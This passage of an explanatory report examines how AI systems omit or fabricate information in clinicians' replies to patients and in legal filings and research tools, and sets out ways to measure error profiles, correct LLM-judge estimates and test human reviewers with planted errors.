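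People also over-rely on advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Physicians can delete a false sentence from a drafted reply in a moment, but they have to write new text to fill a gap, so omissions might go uncorrected more often than fabrications, even when physicians half-notice them.

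### Remedies tested with language models

Training is the most obvious remedy. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

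That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The loss was probably larger where physicians read wrong advice. Half of the group's cases had sound advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The course clearly did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

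Warnings also look weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial whose title states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. It also cites an experiment in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce how much the AI's false claims influenced their reasoning.

Showing sources gives a reader something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered unaided, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

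The sources helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Some physicians had the right answer before they saw a wrong one from the AI. Of these, 23 of 25 kept their answer when no source seemed to support the AI, but only 8 of 23 did when at least one source seemed to support it. Apparent support was not assigned at random, so harder questions may explain some of this difference. Still, the result suggests that a source can mislead readers who think it supports a false claim.

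Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. All 46 physicians in the same experiment did so, and they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts also made their own estimates first, then switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results.

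*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Physicians therefore seem able to answer first and still get help from the AI. For patients' messages, though, answering first would mean writing the reply before seeing the draft, which would remove most of the reason for having one. A physician could instead note the most urgent possibility in a few words before opening the draft, but none of these trials tested that.

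Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical passages such as the names of medicines. Highlighting could have exposed the misspelled drug, but a draft that never mentions ketoacidosis has no passage about it to highlight.

*OmitEHR* (2026) uses a method better suited to omissions, listing facts that an AI-written summary of a hospital stay may have left out. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician considered 56% of the suggestions to be meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 28%. A reviewer who checks ten suggestions would therefore find about three to six omissions worth considering.

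### How much editing a draft needs

Careful review takes time, and repairing a draft can take longer than writing a reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) drew this conclusion from a study of 146,000 portal conversations, published in July. That study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. It did not time clinicians or observe them editing.

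A language model checked whether the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply also appeared in the AI draft. Missing content counted as a false negative because the clinician would have to add it, and extra content in the draft counted as a false positive because the clinician would delete it. Much of the extra content may have been true but unwanted, so the number of false positives is not a count of fabrications.

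Nearly all of the 146,000 conversations were used for training. The three test sets had 300, 100 and 300 messages. Three small open models (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) were tested on all three sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS drafted replies only to the 100 partly synthetic messages, because privacy rules required real messages to stay on the hospital's server. The table gives results for those 100 messages, except for the comparison between clinicians, which used 40 of them.

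| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, basic prompt | 12% | 31% | 0.16 |
| Small models, specially trained | 21% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 20% | 38% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt listing useful themes | 20% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply | 26% | 25% | 0.24 |

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret an F1 of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing, if an addition and a deletion take equal effort. But this compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and writing a new reply. Suppose the clinician wants to send ten sentences. At Gemini's rates, the draft would have about 21 sentences, and the clinician would keep 4, delete 17 and write 6 more. That is 23 edits, compared with 31 for deleting all 21 sentences and writing ten new ones, but a clinician who ignored the draft would only have to write the ten.

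Compared with a blank page, the draft replaces writing 4 sentences with reading and deleting 17. It saves time only if deleting a sentence takes less than about a quarter as long as writing one. In general, a draft is worth editing when

time to delete a sentence / time to write one < precision / (1 − precision).

The limit is about a seventh for the small models with a basic prompt and about a third for another clinician's reply. The formula leaves out recall because the clinician has to write a missing sentence with or without the draft. Recall affects only how much the clinician gains or loses. The formula also leaves out the time spent reading the sentences the clinician keeps, so the real limit is somewhat stricter.

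Dartmouth's conclusion is therefore plausible for long drafts. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the physician edits less than 30% of it. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) notes that the data came from a single health system and that the announcement included no measurements of clinician time or patient outcomes.

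In the last row of the table, the best AI drafts matched a clinician's reply about as well as another clinician's reply did. Most of the edits expected in the other rows must therefore reflect differences in judgement and style, since two competent clinicians would not make errors in three quarters of what they write.

The drafts' tendency to offer treatment plans rather than ask questions does look like a weakness. Across the three test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for the small models with a basic prompt. The models offered a treatment plan in 82% of replies, compared with 19% for clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

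Leaving out a question about symptoms can make the rest of the reply useless, because the right advice depends on the answer. The physician then has to replace the whole draft, even if every sentence in it is true. Prompting the small models with a list of themes raised the share of replies with symptom questions to 26%, and special training raised it to 29%, so this weakness seems fairly easy to reduce.

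### Less effort but not less time

Studies of drafts in live use often find that clinicians feel less burdened but save no time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly, but the time spent reading messages and writing replies did not change. Clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average.

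In another live study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. Physicians sometimes shortened a draft heavily, and one cut a 103-word draft about a patient's knee, elbow and test results to 59 words.

These findings can be reconciled with Dartmouth's, because editing a draft may feel easier than writing a reply from scratch even when it takes as long. A clinician who answers dozens of messages a day may reasonably value the reduced effort. But lower effort can also mean less checking. In Biro's study, 80% of the physicians said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and the group missed two thirds of the errors.

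Clinicians also send drafts unchanged less often in live use than in Biro's simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues cover, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Clinicians who can ignore a bad draft may use mainly the good ones, so the simulation could overstate how many errors reach patients.

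### What is left after review

The catch rates from Biro's study can serve as inputs to the draft-and-filter formulas. Hu and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 70 dangerous ones. The table assumes that half of these contain a false statement and half an omission, and that clinicians use every draft.

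| Arrangement | Dangerous false statements left | Dangerous omissions left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| One physician, catching 35% of false statements and 30% of omissions | 23 | 24 | 47 |
| The same physician, but catching 50% of omissions | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Two such physicians whose misses are independent | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| One physician and a model with half as many dangerous errors | 11 | 12 | 24 |

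If clinicians used only 20% of the drafts, as at Stanford, about nine dangerous replies would go out instead of 47. This assumes that the drafts they use are as risky as the rest and that the drafts they reject do not influence what they write. The figure for two physicians is probably too low, since a plausible draft can mislead both in the same way.

The formulas also include good items that a reviewer wrongly discards, a mistake physicians make too. In 171 cases in Chanda's experiment, the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the physician failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them. An earlier trial that Sánchez describes had a similar result. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

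When physicians catch so few of the errors, changing the model can matter more than adding review. A model that made a third fewer dangerous errors would leave 47 in 1,000 drafts without review, the same number the original model leaves when a physician checks every draft. Better drafts may also make physicians less vigilant, but a model that made half as many dangerous errors would leave only 35 even if physicians stopped catching any.

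## Court filings with invented citations

An invented court case is much easier to catch than a warning missing from a reply to a patient. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case in about a minute and find that it doesn't exist. Invented cases still reach courts because people sign filings without looking up the citations.

Lawyers cite statutes and earlier court decisions to show that the law supports their argument. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer used AI to draft a brief that cited four nonexistent cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). About two weeks later, the opposing side alerted the court. When the judge asked for copies of the four cases, the lawyer submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked her about it at a hearing.

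The court fined her $7,500 in October 2025 and found that she had also misrepresented seven real cases. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. The suspension was also for neglecting other clients, so it doesn't show what penalty she would have received for the invented cases alone.

Courts' responses have varied widely. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations, then ordered the responsible lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the majority of a federal appeals panel only reminded another lawyer to take care, although the dissenting judge wanted sanctions. The problem became widely known in 2023 through Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York court sanctioned lawyers for citing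 cases that ChatGPT had invented.

### How many cases courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with invented citations. It had 912 entries in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 for November 2026.

An entry in the database usually means that a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on material that AI had invented. The database therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. It covers the United States best, because American court records are easier to obtain. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so the number of entries doesn't give an error rate.

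The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI models, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions, and courts often rule months after a filing. Some of the fall could also come from a shift towards errors that are harder to notice.

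Most recorded incidents involve people without a lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classified 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents and attributed 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and law firms. Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), found that self-represented people also account for most of the American cases. Checking citations is harder for them because they may have no legal database and little practice reading court decisions.

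### What it takes to check a citation

The cost of checking depends on what is wrong with the citation. The times in this table are assumptions.

| What is wrong | How to find out | Time per citation | Time for 40 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up its name and number | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| The quotation is false | Open the decision and search for the words | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
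| The case is real but does not support the claim | Read the decision and compare it with the claim | 30 minutes | 20 hours |

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October, or 42%, involved the last kind, a real authority cited for something it does not support. Many filings contain more than one kind, and the Ohio brief had all three.

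A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes asking legal AI tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. Such a tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case but misdescribe it. Looking up the name would only confirm that the case exists. A tool can also correctly describe a real case that a later decision has overturned.

Even the one-minute check happens only if someone suspects it's needed. A fluent draft can lead to the same automation bias as an AI-written reply to a patient, and training does not reliably prevent this. Charlotin's database includes a Mississippi decision from December 2025 in which the court identified five other cases where the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI, although the lawyers had attended training. As with the reports that curl received, the recipients of these filings also spend much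 more time than the little the sender saves.

The work of looking up cases can be shifted back to the sender. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Shay Elbaum's proposal that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. This would expose many invented cases before filing. But someone still has to read what the sender attaches, as the 1,395 pages in Ohio show.

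### Error rates of legal research tools

Specialised legal tools search a collection of real authorities before a model writes the answer, which should reduce invention. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three such tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in American states. The answer key came from a survey that government lawyers compile every year.

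| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research system | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools make opposite errors. On one question, the government's survey listed 38 states that offer an alternative method of calculating eligibility. Westlaw's tool named 49, including 37 of the 38, so a lawyer would have had to check nearly every state anyway. Lexis+ AI named 19, including 15 of the 38, so a lawyer who checked only that list would have missed the other 23.

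The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, checked all 181 of its apparent false positives. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government lawyers had missed the provision. In a smaller check, 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw's tool were correct. If the same share of all the tool's apparent false positives were correct, its precision would rise only to about 55%.

The test conditions also affected the results. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation. When they asked Lexis+ AI a set of 24 questions about three states at a time instead of all of them, half of its answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The test covers one area of statute law and may not predict how well the tools find court decisions.

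Demir tested a different skill, recognising when none of the available authorities fits. Each of the 5,314 items contains a passage from an American court opinion that cites a case. The model must choose the cited case's holding (the legal point it decided) from five options or answer "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case.

On those items, six text-generating models chose a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But Jev answered "none" on 26% of the items that contained the right holding, compared with less than 8% for each text-generating model. The text-generating models ran at low reasoning settings and several were cheap, so the strongest models might do better.

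Combining two models can reduce the more serious error. When Demir accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items. Items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model is therefore worth using if a wrong citation does more than

(12.7 − 3.0) / (18.4 − 9.4) ≈ 1.1

times as much harm as an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this ratio for legal research, but for a court filing it is surely much higher than 1.1.

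An often-quoted range of 17 to 33% for hallucination rates comes from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), who tested the tools of 2024. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) gives the rates as 33% for Westlaw's tool, whose answers averaged 350 words, and 17% for Lexis+ AI, whose answers averaged 219. Longer answers have more room for an error, which could explain roughly half the gap. If Westlaw's tool made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26% of its answers would contain one.

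Newer products still make mistakes. According to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*, in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. A single brief doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### The case that nobody cited

A brief can also go wrong by leaving out controlling authority, which is law the court has to follow. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, on which most states base their own rules, a lawyer who knows of controlling authority that directly contradicts the client's position must tell the court about it if the other side has not.

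Because the rule applies only to a lawyer who acts "knowingly", a lawyer who relied on an AI tool and never saw the adverse case has not broken it, though the lawyer may have breached the separate duty of competence. Charlotin's database doesn't count missed authorities, so its total can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Checking every citation in a brief cannot reveal a relevant one that was left out. Afane and colleagues had this problem when they reviewed STARA's errors. The system gave a source they could read for each false positive, but it had found no relevant provision for any of its 69 false negatives. About a third of the false negatives came from two questions. States word some of the relevant rules very differently, and a keyword filter had discarded provisions with unusual phrasing before they reached the model.

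A citator, which lists later decisions that mention a given case, can lead lawyers to a decision that overturned a case in the brief. It won't help them find a controlling decision that has no connection to anything the brief cites.

The opposing lawyer has every reason to look for adverse authority, and so is a better safeguard against missing it. The disclosure rule also gives some protection against missing a favourable case, because an opponent who knows of a controlling decision against their own side must disclose it. Both protections weaken if the two lawyers use the same research tool and it misses the same case, and both may be absent if the other side has no lawyer.

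New rules on AI deal mainly with fabrications. Demir describes two proposals, one in Texas and one in California. Under the Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The California proposal would have lawyers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A brief could satisfy both and still omit the decision that settles the case.

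### A research memo and a signed brief

A lawyer can reasonably tolerate invented cases in some documents but not others. Suppose the lawyer asks a model for cases that might support an unusual argument, and will read each one before relying on it. An invented case wastes five minutes, while missing a useful one means ten more hours of research. Five minutes is about 0.8% of ten hours, so the model should list any case with more than about a 0.8% chance of being real and useful.

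Now suppose the lawyer is deciding whether to add one more supporting case to a brief that already has several. Leaving it out might do as much harm as losing an hour's work. If the case is invented, the hearing, the fine and the explanations to the client might do as much harm as losing 50. The lawyer should include the case only if the chance that it is real and supports the point is above 50/51, or about 98%. But missing a controlling decision could lose the case, so a brief can't tolerate that omission either.

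NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations and who told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. That accuracy rate would be excellent for a list of leads, but the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the false citations, many of which the lawyer had filed after learning of the problem.

A memo also stops being a list of leads if someone pastes a paragraph from it into a brief, or if a client decides to settle because of what it says. The lawyer then needs to check it as carefully as the new use requires.

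### Checking five citations out of 40

A supervising lawyer who receives a long brief may check only a few of its citations. Bańka and Chudziak's *More Claims, Less Evidence* works out how much confidence such a check should give. If two of 40 citations are invented and the lawyer checks five at random, the brief passes when both invented ones are among the 35 left unchecked. The chance of this is

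35/40 × 34/39 ≈ 76%.

What the lawyer wants to know, though, is how likely a brief that has passed is to be sound. Let p be the share of all briefs that are sound, and q the chance that a flawed brief passes. By Bayes' rule,

chance that a passing brief is sound = p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

The table assumes that half of all briefs contain two invented citations and the rest contain none.

| Citations in the brief | Chance that a flawed brief passes five checks | Chance that a passing brief is sound | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
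|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 53 |

Before any check, a brief has a 50% chance of being sound. Passing five checks raises that to 82% for the short brief but only 53% for the longest. If only 10% of briefs were flawed, passing checks on five of 40 citations would raise the lawyer's confidence from 90% to about 92%.

The effect is much weaker when the number of errors grows with the document. In Bańka and Chudziak's experiments with sets of factual claims, when a fifth of the claims in each flawed set were false, the chance that a passing set was sound fell only from 82% to 76% as the set grew from 10 claims to 80.

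Checking whether all 40 cases exist takes 40 minutes, so there is little reason to check only a sample. Sampling is more tempting when the lawyer has to read the decisions, because reading all of them would take 20 hours. In the model, all claims are equally important and are picked at random. A lawyer can do better by first reading the decisions the argument depends on, though this gives no assurance about the rest.

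### A benchmark that gives no credit for a material hallucination

The scoring in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reflects a judgment about how harmful errors are. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, wrote the benchmark's 120 private tasks, which cover 24 areas of legal practice. In each task, a model receives a set of documents and must produce finished work, such as a report on which of a company's contracts a takeover would affect.

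A rubric lists what the work must contain. An example in LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Three AI judges grade the work, and the task's score is the share of judges that find it meets every criterion. Version 1.1 added a check for hallucinations. The task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor hallucinations do not affect the score.

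A single missed criterion therefore lowers the score as much as a single material hallucination, and further errors don't lower it any more. This scoring suits work that goes straight to a client or a court, where one serious error of either kind may be unacceptable. Models that get some tasks entirely right score higher than models that get most of every task right.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
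|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |

Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same score but make very different kinds of errors. On a task with 57 criteria, these averages imply that Muse Spark would miss about 2.3 criteria and add 1.7 material hallucinations, while GPT-6 Astra would miss about 5.4 and add almost none. If each missed criterion is an omission and nobody reviews the work, Muse Spark is the better choice only when a hallucination does less than about 1.9 times the harm of an omission.

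A reviewer who removed 90% of the hallucinations by comparing each statement with the documents would raise that limit to about 19. For a firm that reviews every draft this carefully, Muse Spark could be much better than the other model, even though their scores are nearly equal. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate figures a buyer needs to make this comparison, along with the share of tasks on which a model misses no more than one or two criteria.

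The benchmark can count omissions because the rubric specifies in advance what the work should contain. Harvey also builds each task around a closed set of documents, and the hallucination check compares the work with those documents. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would find a controlling decision outside that set.

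## How to measure and report an error profile

An error profile records how often a model omits information and how often it fabricates information on a stated task. Like the legal benchmark, it counts the two separately, so readers can decide how much each kind of error matters for their own use.

### What an evaluator should report

A useful profile gives:

1. the task, exact model version, prompt, effort setting, tools and test date
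2. what counts as one item, and the denominator of each rate
3. omissions and fabrications separately, each by severity
4. both rates at two or more operating points
5. the base rate in the test set and, if known, in use
6. how the evaluator compiled the list of things that should be present
7. who or what judged the output, and how often that judge errs in each direction
8. the uncertainty of each figure.

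The choice of denominator can change the size of an improvement as well as the size of a rate. According to OpenAI figures reported by AIgazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The error rate therefore fell by 47% per claim but by 34% per response.

Omissions and fabrications also need different denominators. An omission rate divides the number of missing items by the number that belonged in the output. For fabrications in free text, an evaluator can report the share of listed items that are wrong and the average number of wrong items per document. The usual false-alarm rate can't be calculated there, because it divides by all the false items the model could have written, which nobody can count.

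A report needs several operating points because a change of prompt can look like an improvement when it only makes a system flag more often. Fox and colleagues ran a judge on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labelled, about half of which contained one wrong statement. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well raised the share of flawed texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of correct texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When they set both versions to flag 10% of correct texts, the two caught the same share of flawed ones.

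The test set should include cases with nothing to find. Otherwise evaluators can't measure how often a model invents an item when the right output is an empty list, and readers can't recalculate precision for a lower base rate.

Mistakes in the answer key can make up much of a measured error rate. The August 2026 revision of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on statements drawn from Wikipedia. The model disagreed with the key on 13.6% of them. The researchers examined 20 of these disagreements, and in 12 the key was wrong or ambiguous. If the same share holds for all the disagreements, the model's real error rate was about 5%, though with a sample of 20 it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

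To measure omissions, someone should compile the answer key from the source before seeing any model's output. A key pooled from the tested models' outputs lacks whatever they all missed, so it makes every model's recall look too high.

Treating several measurements of the same case as independent can understate uncertainty. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges compare pairs of responses. Ten votes on each of 100 pairs are not 1,000 independent observations, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not. The same problem arises when one long document supplies many errors. An evaluator can address this by resampling whole documents when calculating the interval.

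A profile also applies to only one version of a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking made more errors than its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking, on both measures. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so that score alone would not show most of the change.

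### The cost ratio inside a single score

Any score that combines the two errors has to weigh one against the other. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* points out that accuracy gives them equal weight, so choosing a sentencing tool by its accuracy means counting a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. The net score in AA-Omniscience also uses a fixed weight, with each wrong answer cancelling one right answer.

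F1 hides its weighting better. It belongs to a family of scores, F-beta, defined for precision P and recall R as

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

Setting β to 1 gives F1. A higher β gives more weight to recall, and F2 is a common choice where omissions matter more.

Suppose 200 recorded meetings produced 1,000 action items, such as a promise to send the budget by Friday. System C lists 900 of them and invents 450 others, while System D lists 700 and invents 50. A missed item adds 30 minutes of later work, and an invented one adds six minutes because the person named usually notices the mistake.

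| Measure | System C | System D | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 93% | D |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | C |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | D |
| F2 | 0.84 | 0.74 | C |
| Cost if an invention takes 6 minutes | 5,700 minutes | 9,300 minutes | C |
| Cost if an invention takes 30 minutes | 16,500 minutes | 10,500 minutes | D |

F1 favours system D, which would cost this organisation 63% more than C. The expected cost is simply

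cost = fabrications × cost of each + omissions × cost of each.

C omits 200 fewer items than D and fabricates 400 more, so the two do equal total harm when a fabrication is half as harmful as an omission. To choose between them, a buyer only needs to know whether a fabrication is more or less harmful than that.

The ratio implied by an F-score can be worked out by asking how many extra fabrications would cancel the gain from finding one more item. On a fixed test set, for small changes around a score of F, the answer is (1 + β²)/F − 1. Turning this upside down gives the harm of a fabrication relative to an omission:

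implied cost ratio = F / (1 + β² − F).

A fabrication counts two thirds as much as an omission at an F1 of 0.8, but only a quarter as much at an F1 of 0.4. So the weighting depends on how hard the test is, which is unrelated to the harm the errors cause. F2 agrees with the time calculation above because, near these scores, it counts a fabrication about 0.2 times as much as an omission, which happens to match the ratio of six minutes to 30.

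*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes replacing F1 with a score that includes an explicit cost ratio, the cost of a missed vulnerability divided by the cost of a false alarm. This report uses the inverse, so anyone who reports a cost ratio needs to say which error's cost is the numerator. Publishing both error counts avoids this problem because readers can apply their own costs.

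### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Many evaluators use an LLM judge to count errors, and report the share of outputs it flags as if it were the share with an error. Let d be the judge's detection rate, a its false-alarm rate and t the true share of outputs with the error. The judge flags a share f = t × d + (1 − t) × a. Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

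*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The study of clinical notes supplies realistic rates. Its method of checking facts one by one detected 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. If that method flags 10% of a clinic's notes, the estimated share with an omission is

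(10 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7) ≈ 33%.

The raw figure of 10% would have understated the problem by more than a factor of three.

The best simple judge in that study had rates of 8.3% and 6.5%, only 1.8 points apart. If it flags 7% of notes, the estimated share of notes with omissions is 28%, but if it flags 8%, the estimate rises to 83%. Because such a small change in flags moves the estimate so much, this judge is useless for measuring how common omissions are.

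Even the better method leaves wide uncertainty. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an interval that accounts for sampling error in both the notes under test and the smaller labelled set used to measure the judge. With 1,000 notes to assess and the judge's rates measured on 293 notes with omissions and 112 clean ones, the basic version of their formula gives an interval of about 19% to 48% for the 33% estimate. Most of that width comes from the labelled notes, so adding more unlabelled ones would narrow it only slightly.

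The judge's rates also have to be measured on notes similar to the clinic's. On real notes from commercial scribes, the same method's rates were 51.7% and 22.4%. With those rates and 10% of notes flagged, the formula gives about −42%. An impossible result like this means the clinic's notes differ from the ones used to measure the judge.

Comparing two models is even riskier, because a judge may be better at grading one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two open models on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. By those answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

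| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points |
|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Correction with the same judge rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 (interval from −63.5 to 52.8) |
| Human-labelled sample, refined with the judge's verdicts | 14.9 |

The correction made the results worse when it assumed that the judge was equally good on both models. The judge passed right answers more often than wrong ones, by 38 percentage points for Qwen but only 9 for Gemma. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any error in the pass rates. The last method put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead.

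Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model, publishing both of its rates with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor. For an error profile, the evaluator also has to do this separately for omissions and fabrications, since a judge that finds most fabrications may find hardly any omissions.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A deployer who knows what errors a model makes still needs to find out how many of them reviewers catch. In a planted-error audit, the deployer inserts known errors into drafts, puts the drafts through ordinary review and counts how many of those errors are corrected. Counting corrections in ordinary drafts isn't enough, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

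Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used this method to test AI peer reviewers. He planted 145 errors in 55 conference manuscripts, for example by changing a speed-up in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. The contradicting evidence stayed in the manuscript, so an attentive reader could have found every error. A review got credit only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong, so vague criticism did not count.

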